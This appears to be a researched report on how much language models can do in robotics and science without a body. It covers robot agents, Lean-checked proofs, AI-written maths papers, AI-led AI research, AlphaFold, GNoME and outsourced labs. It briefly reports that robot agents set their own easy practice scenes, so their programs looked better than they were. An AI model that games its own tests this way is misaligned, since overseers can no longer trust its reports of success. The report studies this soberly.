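Small failure rates add up over a long job. If a robot completes each action 99% of the time, and failures are independent, it will complete 50 actions in a row only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better. Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on physical tasks, but they allow eight tries. A robot that succeeded on only 44% of independent tries would also reach 99% in eight. They count retries because recovering from mistakes is part of skilled work, and their robots could use what happened on one try to improve the next.

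A robot can try again if a pin misses its hole, but a mistake with a pan of hot oil could injure someone. Large humanoids are particularly dangerous when they fall. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions and materials, weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the floor with about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

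Computation can search for dangerous situations in simulation and check a plan before the robot moves, but showing that a robot is reliable in the real world takes many physical trials. After *n* trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flawless trials. The control programs in Wang and colleagues' physical tests took a median of 3.8 minutes per trial. At that speed, 30,000 trials would take one robot about 79 days of continuous operation. A fleet of 80 robots could finish in a day, but somebody would have to buy and maintain them, and the result would cover only the conditions tested.

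### Eureka: a language model writes the goals

Eureka, published by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues in 2023, was the first well-known demonstration that language models could help train robots. It used a language model for the tedious job of writing a reward function, a short program that scores a robot's behaviour as the robot learns by trial and error. To teach a hand to spin a pen, for example, an engineer might reward fast rotation and subtract points when the pen moves away from the palm. If the reward and penalty are poorly balanced, the hand may learn to hold the pen still or throw it.

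The Eureka loop works like this:

1. The language model GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes several reward functions.
2. The simulator trains a separate controller with each one.
3. Software measures how well each controller performs the actual task, and how each part of the reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads the results for the best reward function and writes an improved set.
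5. The loop repeats from step 2.

Eureka's reward functions did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and with training split into stages, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the loop depended on thousands of simulated runs per minute. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also had the language model choose the ranges for domain randomisation, and the researchers transferred the result to a real robot dog, which balanced on a yoga ball. But the improvement still took place in simulation, and the researchers used the real robot only at the end.

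Later systems gave the model more of the work. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent ran a series of training experiments for a simulated four-legged robot. Besides changing the reward, it had to handle terrain generation, simulator start-up problems and four processors running at once, which is closer to a robotics researcher's usual work.

### Project Fetch

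Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a language model helps people who are new to robots. The company divided eight of its researchers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

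Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot dog and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect claims online, abandoned the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But that team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball on its own. With only two teams, differences in skill or luck could explain much of the result. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff use Claude every day, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

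In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) removed the human programmers. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered a prompt and approved commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average. A year earlier, without human help, Opus 4.1 could not get past connecting to the robot.

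Opus 4.7 still didn't fetch the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but not with enough control. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did fetch it, which suggests that the hardware was adequate and that Claude lacked skill at programming movement with continuous corrections. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably do it with more time and supporting software.

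The comparison involved beginners, so it doesn't show that Claude was faster than a roboticist. The robot also came with software that kept it walking and balanced, one of the hardest parts of the problem. The project does show that a language model can quickly work out how to operate a machine that somebody else has built and made stable.

### Agents that run experiments on real robots

Xiao and colleagues, including Goldberg, gave coding agents more control over the research. They built eight stations, each with two robot arms, and divided the work into two stages.

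In the first stage, people helped an agent set up a task. They recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agent wrote software to tell them apart. It also wrote routines that put the objects back after each attempt, within fixed safety limits. In the second stage, the agent worked without people. It read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robot, studied the recordings and tried again. The agents developed methods for pushing the T-shaped block, inserting pins and cutting a plastic cable tie. The notes from pin insertion helped a later group of agents learn to insert a graphics card into a computer.

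Adding robots sped up the work, but less than proportionally. Increasing from one agent and one robot to eight of each cut the block task from about five hours to two, and the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Agents in the larger group spent more time reading each other's work, so each robot sat idle more of the time. Thinking and coordination took a significant share of the time in these experiments, and a faster model could have shortened both.

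Wang and colleagues tested whether practice by agents prepares robots for situations that someone else sets up. Three models had up to 12 hours to practise each of five physical tasks, such as standing a cup upright or spelling a word with letter blocks. An operator then arranged ten new scenes for each task. Including partial credit, the control programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.2%, those by GPT-6 Astra 41.4%, and those by Opus 5 35.6%.

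Practice had made the programs look better than they were. Practice ended when the robot succeeded ten times in a row. Six programs reached that point, but only one of them then succeeded in all ten new scenes. The agents had reset the practice scenes themselves and seldom created difficult ones. Only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice positions for the T-shaped block required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10.

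Many of the failures were errors of judgement. In 87 of the 116 trials that fell short, the program stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen, often after one bad result. Fable 5.1, for example, limited the arm's reach to 49 centimetres, although tilting the gripper would have extended it to 56. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found similar errors in simulation. Agents had useful information about what went wrong but often failed to use it to improve their programs, and they tended to patch an old approach when they should have replaced it.

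This moderately supports the view that better reasoning would help. The rankings in Wang and colleagues' simulated tests also roughly followed the models' scores on a general measure of AI ability, and a model that couldn't process images directly sometimes did better than one that could. But the rankings are uncertain, because repeated runs with the same model often produced quite different results.

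### Language models directing robots

A language model can also direct a robot while it works. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) gave six models control of a small wheeled robot in an office and asked them to deliver butter. The robot had no arms and came with its own navigation software, so the test measured judgement and planning more than control of movement. Each model attempted the whole delivery five times, as well as each of five smaller tasks, such as working out which package contained butter.

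The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts. Three people who used the same controls remotely, without knowing the layout of the office, averaged 95%. When the person receiving a delivery had left their usual place, no model noticed and asked where they were. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery, before anyone could have picked up the butter. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of a bag until it lost track of the robot's position. In earlier testing, models drove the robot down stairs, in some cases because they did not know it had wheels.

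These results strongly suggest that the models of 2025 could do well on written tests without being competent at running a robot. A version of Gemini that Google adapted for robotics scored only 27%, so training aimed at physical reasoning did not obviously help. But some of the failures, such as leaving too early, had little to do with the physical world, and all six models are now at least a year old.

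Newer models do better at planning. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3% of 157 planning tasks, many of them household, navigation or scientific procedures. On 182 manipulation tasks, Opus 5.5 had the best score, 47.8%. The simulated robots often completed the early steps and then dropped the object, put it in the wrong part of the right fixture, or stopped too soon.

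A model that checks the scene as it goes can correct some of these mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' physical tests, Astra scored 88% when it chose each movement after looking at new images, compared with 41.4% when it wrote a program in advance. However, the step-by-step method was tested on only five scenes per task, and a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for the program written in advance. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which analysed Astra's performance on 12 manipulation benchmarks, also found that Astra could recover from some errors but had trouble with grasping and alignment.

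General-purpose models sometimes do better than specialised ones. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), one succeeded at 73.2% of short tasks, more than any of the trained robot models in the comparison. Its success rate also varied least when the researchers changed the objects, backgrounds or wording. This differs from the RoboColiseum result, probably because the two benchmarks use different tasks and compare different systems. Broad training seems to help a robot more with unfamiliar instructions than with difficult grips.

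Models do much worse in harder simulations. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* reports that three leading models, including Astra and Opus 5.5, failed every test task in a collection meant to resemble real physical work. On an easier set, they completed 18% to 35% of the tasks that used a fixed arm, and did worse with robots that had more joints to control.

### How much of robotics has reasoning solved?

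Experiments on real machines have shown that language models can operate an unfamiliar robot, write software for it and improve its performance at tabletop tasks. People had built the robots, and in the research by Xiao and colleagues, people also helped set up each task. The models' skill has grown quickly, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement they measured to general progress in AI rather than a special effort to make Claude better at robotics.

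The evidence only partly supports the claim that better reasoning will produce robots with general manual skill. Stronger models tend to control robots better, and many recorded failures came from poor decisions that a more capable system might avoid. But these models still fail at simple grasps, and nobody has shown that they could learn fine touch without new sensors and recordings.

These experiments don't show that a system without a body could design much better robots, get them manufactured, or make them reliable over months in strangers' homes. They also don't show how much faster robotics as a whole would advance. Project Fetch timed a few hours of programming, and Xiao and colleagues measured how long agents took to learn single tasks. Developing a useful robot also involves building prototypes, waiting for parts and finding out what breaks.

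## Which scientific work can be done by reasoning and computation alone?

Plenty of scientific work involves no physical test, though engineers eventually have to try a robot on a real floor. How much scientific work a system without a body could do depends mainly on how ideas can be checked. A language model can produce thousands of conjectures in an afternoon, but most will be wrong or useless, so the system also needs a way to pick out the good ones. That check can come from four sources.

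| Where the check comes from | Example of a question | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Are there infinitely many primes? | Going through the steps |
| A program that runs | Is this sorting method faster? | A computer and time on it |
| Existing data | What shape is this protein, given thousands of similar ones? | Measurements that somebody has already made |
| A new measurement | Does this drug lower blood pressure? | Equipment, materials and often patients |

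Only a new measurement requires physical work, usually in a laboratory. Most projects need more than one kind of check. A drug company may choose a target using old data and search for molecules that fit it using a program, but it still needs a trial to find out whether patients get better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used it to release a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is above 1, the function is:

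ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann zeta function, extended in the standard way across the complex numbers, equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If he was right, the number of primes below any given point stays as close as possible to the usual estimate.

Alpöge's proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean. A version in ordinary mathematical writing runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and he has not released it. The day after he posted the code, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

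1. The code states the hypothesis correctly. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reproduced this.
3. The theorem that Alpöge's code proves is the one in Mathlib. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, including some from outside contributors, agreed.

A mathematician needs to judge only the statement of the hypothesis, which is very short. A proof checker could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written the core of Lean's checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in every version.

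A computer can settle a famous question without anyone making a measurement or reading the whole argument. The certificate covers only the proof, not how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, so it doesn't show that an AI could have found the proof alone.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a budget

A benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is better evidence about what models can do without a mathematician. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof in Lean (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

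GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software around the model. Astra solved five problems in total across all attempts.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
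| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, and nearly all of that was spent on failures. This is tolerable in mathematics because the checker automatically rejects bad proofs, so a failed attempt wastes money but doesn't mislead anyone.

The scores probably understate how well the models reason, because writing a proof in Lean takes a lot of work beyond finding the proof. When an OpenAI model resolved an Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

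Progress since then has been quick. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each published family, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

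Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean proof. People have to check the others by reading them, and readers soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first withdrawals. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

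Checking the rest will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. News reports disagree about whether OpenAI's outside advisory group confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says it did, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them.

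OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. A Lean proof wouldn't help verify it, since the proof doesn't record how anyone found the argument. It also doesn't show that the ideas are new. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper, from August, used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

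### The status of the Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether they allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that the equations do allow this. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, producing roughly 130 billion tokens of output. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

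The proof uses an outside force on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, said the problem had "apparently been settled". It has not formally accepted the solution. Before it can do so, its rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

A month later Anders Hansen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So there is good evidence that the theorem is true, but the machine check doesn't show that the 166-page paper is correct. People trying to understand that paper have not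 learned much from it so far. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

How independently the system worked is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the two had kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denies that it did. On 20 November he and Alpöge claimed a blow-up with no outside force, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

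OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, is even harder to assess because the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Answers that a program can test

Some mathematical problems are solved by finding an object instead of an argument. Epoch AI has another collection of unsolved problems, described on its *FrontierMath* page, for which mathematicians wrote programs that can test a proposed answer. One problem is to find a curve with certain unusual properties. This may be extremely hard, but once somebody has an equation for a curve, a computer can check whether it has those properties.

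AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, relies on tests like this. A language model writes programs, other software runs and scores them, and the best programs go into the next prompt for the model to improve. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that one method covered so many areas.

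The same approach works for software whenever the goal is easy to measure. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests left out, whereas a Lean proof covers every case in the statement of the theorem.

### AI research carried out by AI

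AI research looks like an ideal field for a system without a body, and AI companies' own measurements suggest that AI systems already do a good deal of it. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

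That month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the raters may well have blind spots similar to Claude's. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude leads a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share could rise a lot while the next model arrives only slightly sooner.

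Kirgis and colleagues, who work outside the companies, tested the quality of such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The test covered only two questions, the original authors may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have come out since. Still, it makes sense that the engineering was good and the papers were poor, because code can be tested automatically, but no program can determine whether an experiment answers an interesting question or whether a reader should believe the conclusion.

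Training runs are experiments too, and they take chips, electricity and time. A common approximation for the number of calculations needed to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND calculations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 100 billion adjustable values trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. On 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, the run takes about 17 days, however clever the researcher who planned it. A run with a thousandth of the computing takes 25 minutes, so researchers try most ideas at a small scale first. Better judgement about which small results will hold up at full size would avoid many long runs. But some effects appear only in large models, so finding them requires training one.

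None of these results settles whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would sustain itself, a question Cunningham and colleagues took up in September 2026. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. It assumes that software efficiency S grows with total research effort to date, R, according to S = Rʳ, and that AI systems do all the research, so doubling S also doubles the effort per month.

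- If r is 2, each doubling of S takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the one before. Since the effort arrives twice as fast each time, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates.
- If r is ½, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the one before. Even with the effort arriving twice as fast, it takes twice as long, and progress slows down.

The model does not account for computing hardware. If every idea needs a training run, doubling the number of artificial researchers will less than double the effective research effort, because they will have to share the same chips. The companies' figures on how much work AI does are compatible with either value of r.

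### AlphaFold and fifty years of crystals

AlphaFold is the best-known case of using a computer to answer questions that used to require a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape strongly affects what it does. To find the shape by X-ray crystallography, researchers make and purify the protein, get it to form crystals, and record how the crystals scatter X-rays. This can take months or years, and some proteins never crystallise.

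In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as experiments did. It had learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. It also used large databases of protein sequences from many species. If two positions in a protein tend to change together as species evolve, they are often close together in the folded shape, so the sequences contain indirect evidence about structure. Laboratories had produced both kinds of data at enormous cost, and most of the scientists involved did not know that the data would be used to train an AI system.

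Testing AlphaFold also depended on laboratory experiments. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP collect protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and ask teams to predict them from the sequence alone. AlphaFold's developers could claim success in 2020 because other people had made new measurements to compare its predictions with.

AlphaFold's success depended on better methods as well as data. In the 2018 competition, the first version had a median score of just under 60 out of 100 on the hardest category of proteins. The second version scored 87 two years later, and it had learned from structures released no later than April 2018. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from better methods applied to measurements that had been available to everyone. Some of it came from training the system on its own output. John Jumper and colleagues,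 who described the system in *Nature* in 2021, had it predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, then retrained it with the most confident predictions included.

This is probably the strongest example in favour of a system without a body, because it shows that a field can have the data to answer a question for years without knowing how to extract the answer. Other archives like the Protein Data Bank may exist, but few are as large, consistent and freely available.

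### GNoME and the difference between proposing and establishing

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced "millions of new materials" from a system called GNoME, which Amil Merchant and colleagues describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). GNoME starts from known crystals and proposes changes, such as swapping one element for a similar one. A neural network estimates the energy of each proposed crystal. Ordinary physics software then calculates the energy of the promising ones more carefully, and the network trains on the results.

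A crystal counts as stable if it cannot lower its energy by turning into some other combination of materials:

ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best alternative)

If ΔE is zero or less, the crystal should be stable, at least at absolute zero. Merchant and colleagues found 2.2 million candidates that looked stable compared with previously known materials. When they also compared the candidates with one another, about 381,000 still looked stable. The number fell because a crystal is judged stable only relative to the alternatives considered so far, so discovering a new alternative can remove it from the list.

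Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which nobody is likely to use in a product. Many others were small variations on familiar compounds. The calculations also assume that each type of atom has a fixed place in the crystal, but in real materials similar atoms often mix at random. Several crystals that GNoME lists as new could therefore be one known, disordered material.

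Google DeepMind defended its paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Merchant and colleagues had counted 736. Those matches are good evidence that the predictions contain real information, but they cover only about 0.2% of the 381,000, and chemists tend to choose the compounds that are easiest to make. The matches also provide little evidence about whether a material conducts electricity well or survives in a battery.

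Treating the list as a set of proposals resolves most of the dispute. GNoME's software checked each crystal against a theory of how electrons behave, which rules out many bad ideas, but a material is established only when somebody makes and measures it. The list of 381,000 candidates is much more valuable to a laboratory that can choose the right hundred than to one that would have to try them all.

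### When past measurements run short

Systems like AlphaFold are trained on past measurements of protein structures. Anyone can train another model on the same structures, but the questions that can be answered with them eventually run out.

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's protein structure predictions were much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. Proteins with few known relatives are often the ones biologists would most like help with.

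More data brings smaller and smaller improvements in many fields. The error of a prediction often falls roughly like this, where n is the number of measurements:

error = a × n^(−b)

If b is 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as many measurements, which would be hard for a field that has spent 50 years collecting its data. A cleverer system may find a method with a smaller a or a larger b, as AlphaFold's developers in effect did between 2018 and 2020, but nobody knows in advance how much further a better method can reduce the error using a given archive.

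Some stored data also goes out of date. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast was trained on 39 years of weather records and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Each forecast has to start from the present state of the atmosphere, so the model depends on continuing measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations. Researchers who study a fast-changing virus also need new data, whereas a protein structure determined in 1985 is still as useful as it was then.

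The most serious data shortage arises when an archive, however large, lacks the measurement that a question calls for. The Protein Data Bank mostly contains still pictures of proteins, often from crystals. It has much less about how they move, and it doesn't record what happens to a patient who takes a drug that blocks one of them. A system that had studied the whole archive would still need a clinical trial to find that out.

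## How can a system without a body get experiments done?

When a system without a body needs a new measurement, it has to get a person or a machine to make it. There are three main channels for this:

- Human researchers follow the system's plan in their own laboratory.
- An outside laboratory does the work for a fee, often from instructions that arrive over the internet.
- A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and automated equipment carries them out, runs the whole cycle.

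A system without a body can have experiments done by a researcher, an outside laboratory or a self-driving laboratory. In each case, the system turns a hypothesis into a plan, people or machines carry it out, and the system can use the resulting data to choose the next experiment. No written plan covers everything, and the three options differ mainly in how they deal with the gaps. An experienced researcher fills them as they come up. An outside laboratory avoids many of them by selling standard services. The engineers who build a self-driving laboratory have to fill nearly all of them in advance, so these laboratories are fast but do only a few kinds of experiment.

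| | Human researchers | Outside laboratory | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Often a handful of experiments per round | From one sample to thousands; results in a day for simple tests, months for large studies | Up to thousands of experiments a day |
| Cost | Mostly salaries, space and equipment | A price per sample or per project | A large initial cost, then mostly materials |
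| Range | Almost anything a skilled person can do | Whatever the laboratory offers | The few kinds its engineers have automated |
| Where people intervene | All of the handwork, and usually the choice of what to test | Shipping, moving samples, unusual steps | Supplies, repairs and changes of method |

The last two columns overlap, since some outside laboratories are almost fully automated and a language model can send them instructions directly.

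### Human researchers who follow a plan

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a goal, and copies of the company's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them and debate them in pairs. Each win raises a hypothesis's Elo rating, the measure that chess players use. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected share of debates that A wins is:

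1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. The judge is also a language model, so a high rating shows only that the model tends to favor that hypothesis over others, and people still have to test it.

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked the system for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. It suggested three types of drug, and Peltz added two choices of his own. His laboratory tested all five on small clumps of human liver tissue. Two of the system's three suggestions reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. People still chose the question, ran the experiments and checked the results. The outcome is encouraging, but the test was very small. If exactly two of the five were going to work and the system had picked its three at random, it would have picked both 30% of the time.

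In another test, José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how a family of genetic parasites spreads between different species of bacteria. Their group had worked on the problem for years and had concluded, but not yet published, that the parasites use tails from different viruses. Within two days the system ranked the same answer first. The laboratory work was already finished, so the test took little extra work. But *New Scientist* pointed out that the group had published part of the answer in 2023, and that the system had access to that paper. The case is good evidence that the system could combine scattered findings, but weaker evidence that it could have reached the answer without them.

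Robin, a system that the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described in May 2025, also analyses the results. Researchers asked it to find treatments for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed that a treatment should help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested ten of them. Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment and proposed more drugs. The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from idea to paper.

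FutureHouse's scientists chose the disease, did all the physical work and judged whether the analysis made sense. Their result comes from cells in a dish, so it is far from showing that the drug helps patients. Relying on people to run experiments is slow even when the thinking is fast, because a small team can test only a few ideas at a time.

Anthropic reported some of the strongest results of 2026 from this kind of collaboration in August, when it said that Claude had designed proteins that stick to chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, some designs did better than those of human experts, though Anthropic planned to publish more measurements to confirm its figures. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that checking such results is more complex and expensive than checking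 mathematics.

Software companies have also tried to automate more of the work around experiments. According to R&D World, Anthropic's Claude Science connects Claude to more than 60 scientific databases and other sources. One agent divides a task among others, and another checks citations and calculations. At an event in January, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the US drug regulator without their involvement.

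### Outside laboratories

Companies and universities already pay other laboratories to run experiments, and a system without a body could place the same orders. Some services are fast. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) sent DNA samples from a laboratory trial to a sequencing company and had the results within 24 hours. Animal studies and clinical trials can take months or years, whoever orders them.

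A cloud laboratory extends this arrangement to many kinds of equipment. Carnegie Mellon University opened one in 2024 at a cost of about $40 million, with more than 200 scientific instruments. Users describe an experiment in code, and the laboratory's machines and staff carry it out. This suits a language model, which only has to write the code. But the model can use only the instruments and commands the laboratory offers, and technicians still load machines and carry samples between them.

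A customer also needs to ship materials, pay, sign contracts and answer questions about safety. Ma and Narayanan's internet agent relied on a cooperative person for this kind of help. An AI company can provide the bank account and legal identity. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Anthropic divides its experiments between its own facilities and external partners, as most biotechnology companies do. The article quotes Kauderer-Abrams as saying that the final test in biology "will be for a while in real lab work".

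Outside laboratories are least useful when nobody knows what to look for. A technician filling an order will return the requested measurement, but may not mention an odd smell or colour that would have made a researcher investigate. A system could pay extra for photographs and open-ended notes with every sample, but it would have to think of this beforehand.

### Adam, the robot scientist

The idea of a laboratory that chooses its own experiments is much older than language models. In the 2000s Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales built Adam, a roomful of robots that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions but did not know which genes were responsible. Adam looked for the missing genes like this:

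1. It compared a logical model of yeast's chemistry with known genes from other organisms, and guessed which yeast genes might be responsible.
2. It worked out what should happen to yeast that lacked one of those genes when it grew on different nutrients.
3. It grew the yeast and measured the growth.
4. It compared the measurements with the predictions and revised its hypotheses.

The robot scientist Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. People had chosen the field, written the model and supplied the yeast, and a technician added materials and removed waste. In 2009 King and colleagues reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12 that were new. They checked its conclusions about three genes with experiments done by hand, and the results matched.

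In 2004 King's group tested an earlier version of the system against two simpler ways of choosing experiments to identify what a gene does. The software chose the experiment that would rule out the most hypotheses for its cost. It needed about a third as much money as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It performed about as well as people. This is clear evidence that good reasoning can replace many experiments, but the researchers had limited the problem to a short list of possible answers. Without such a list, a biologist can't calculate which experiment will rule out the most hypotheses.

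### The A-Lab's new materials

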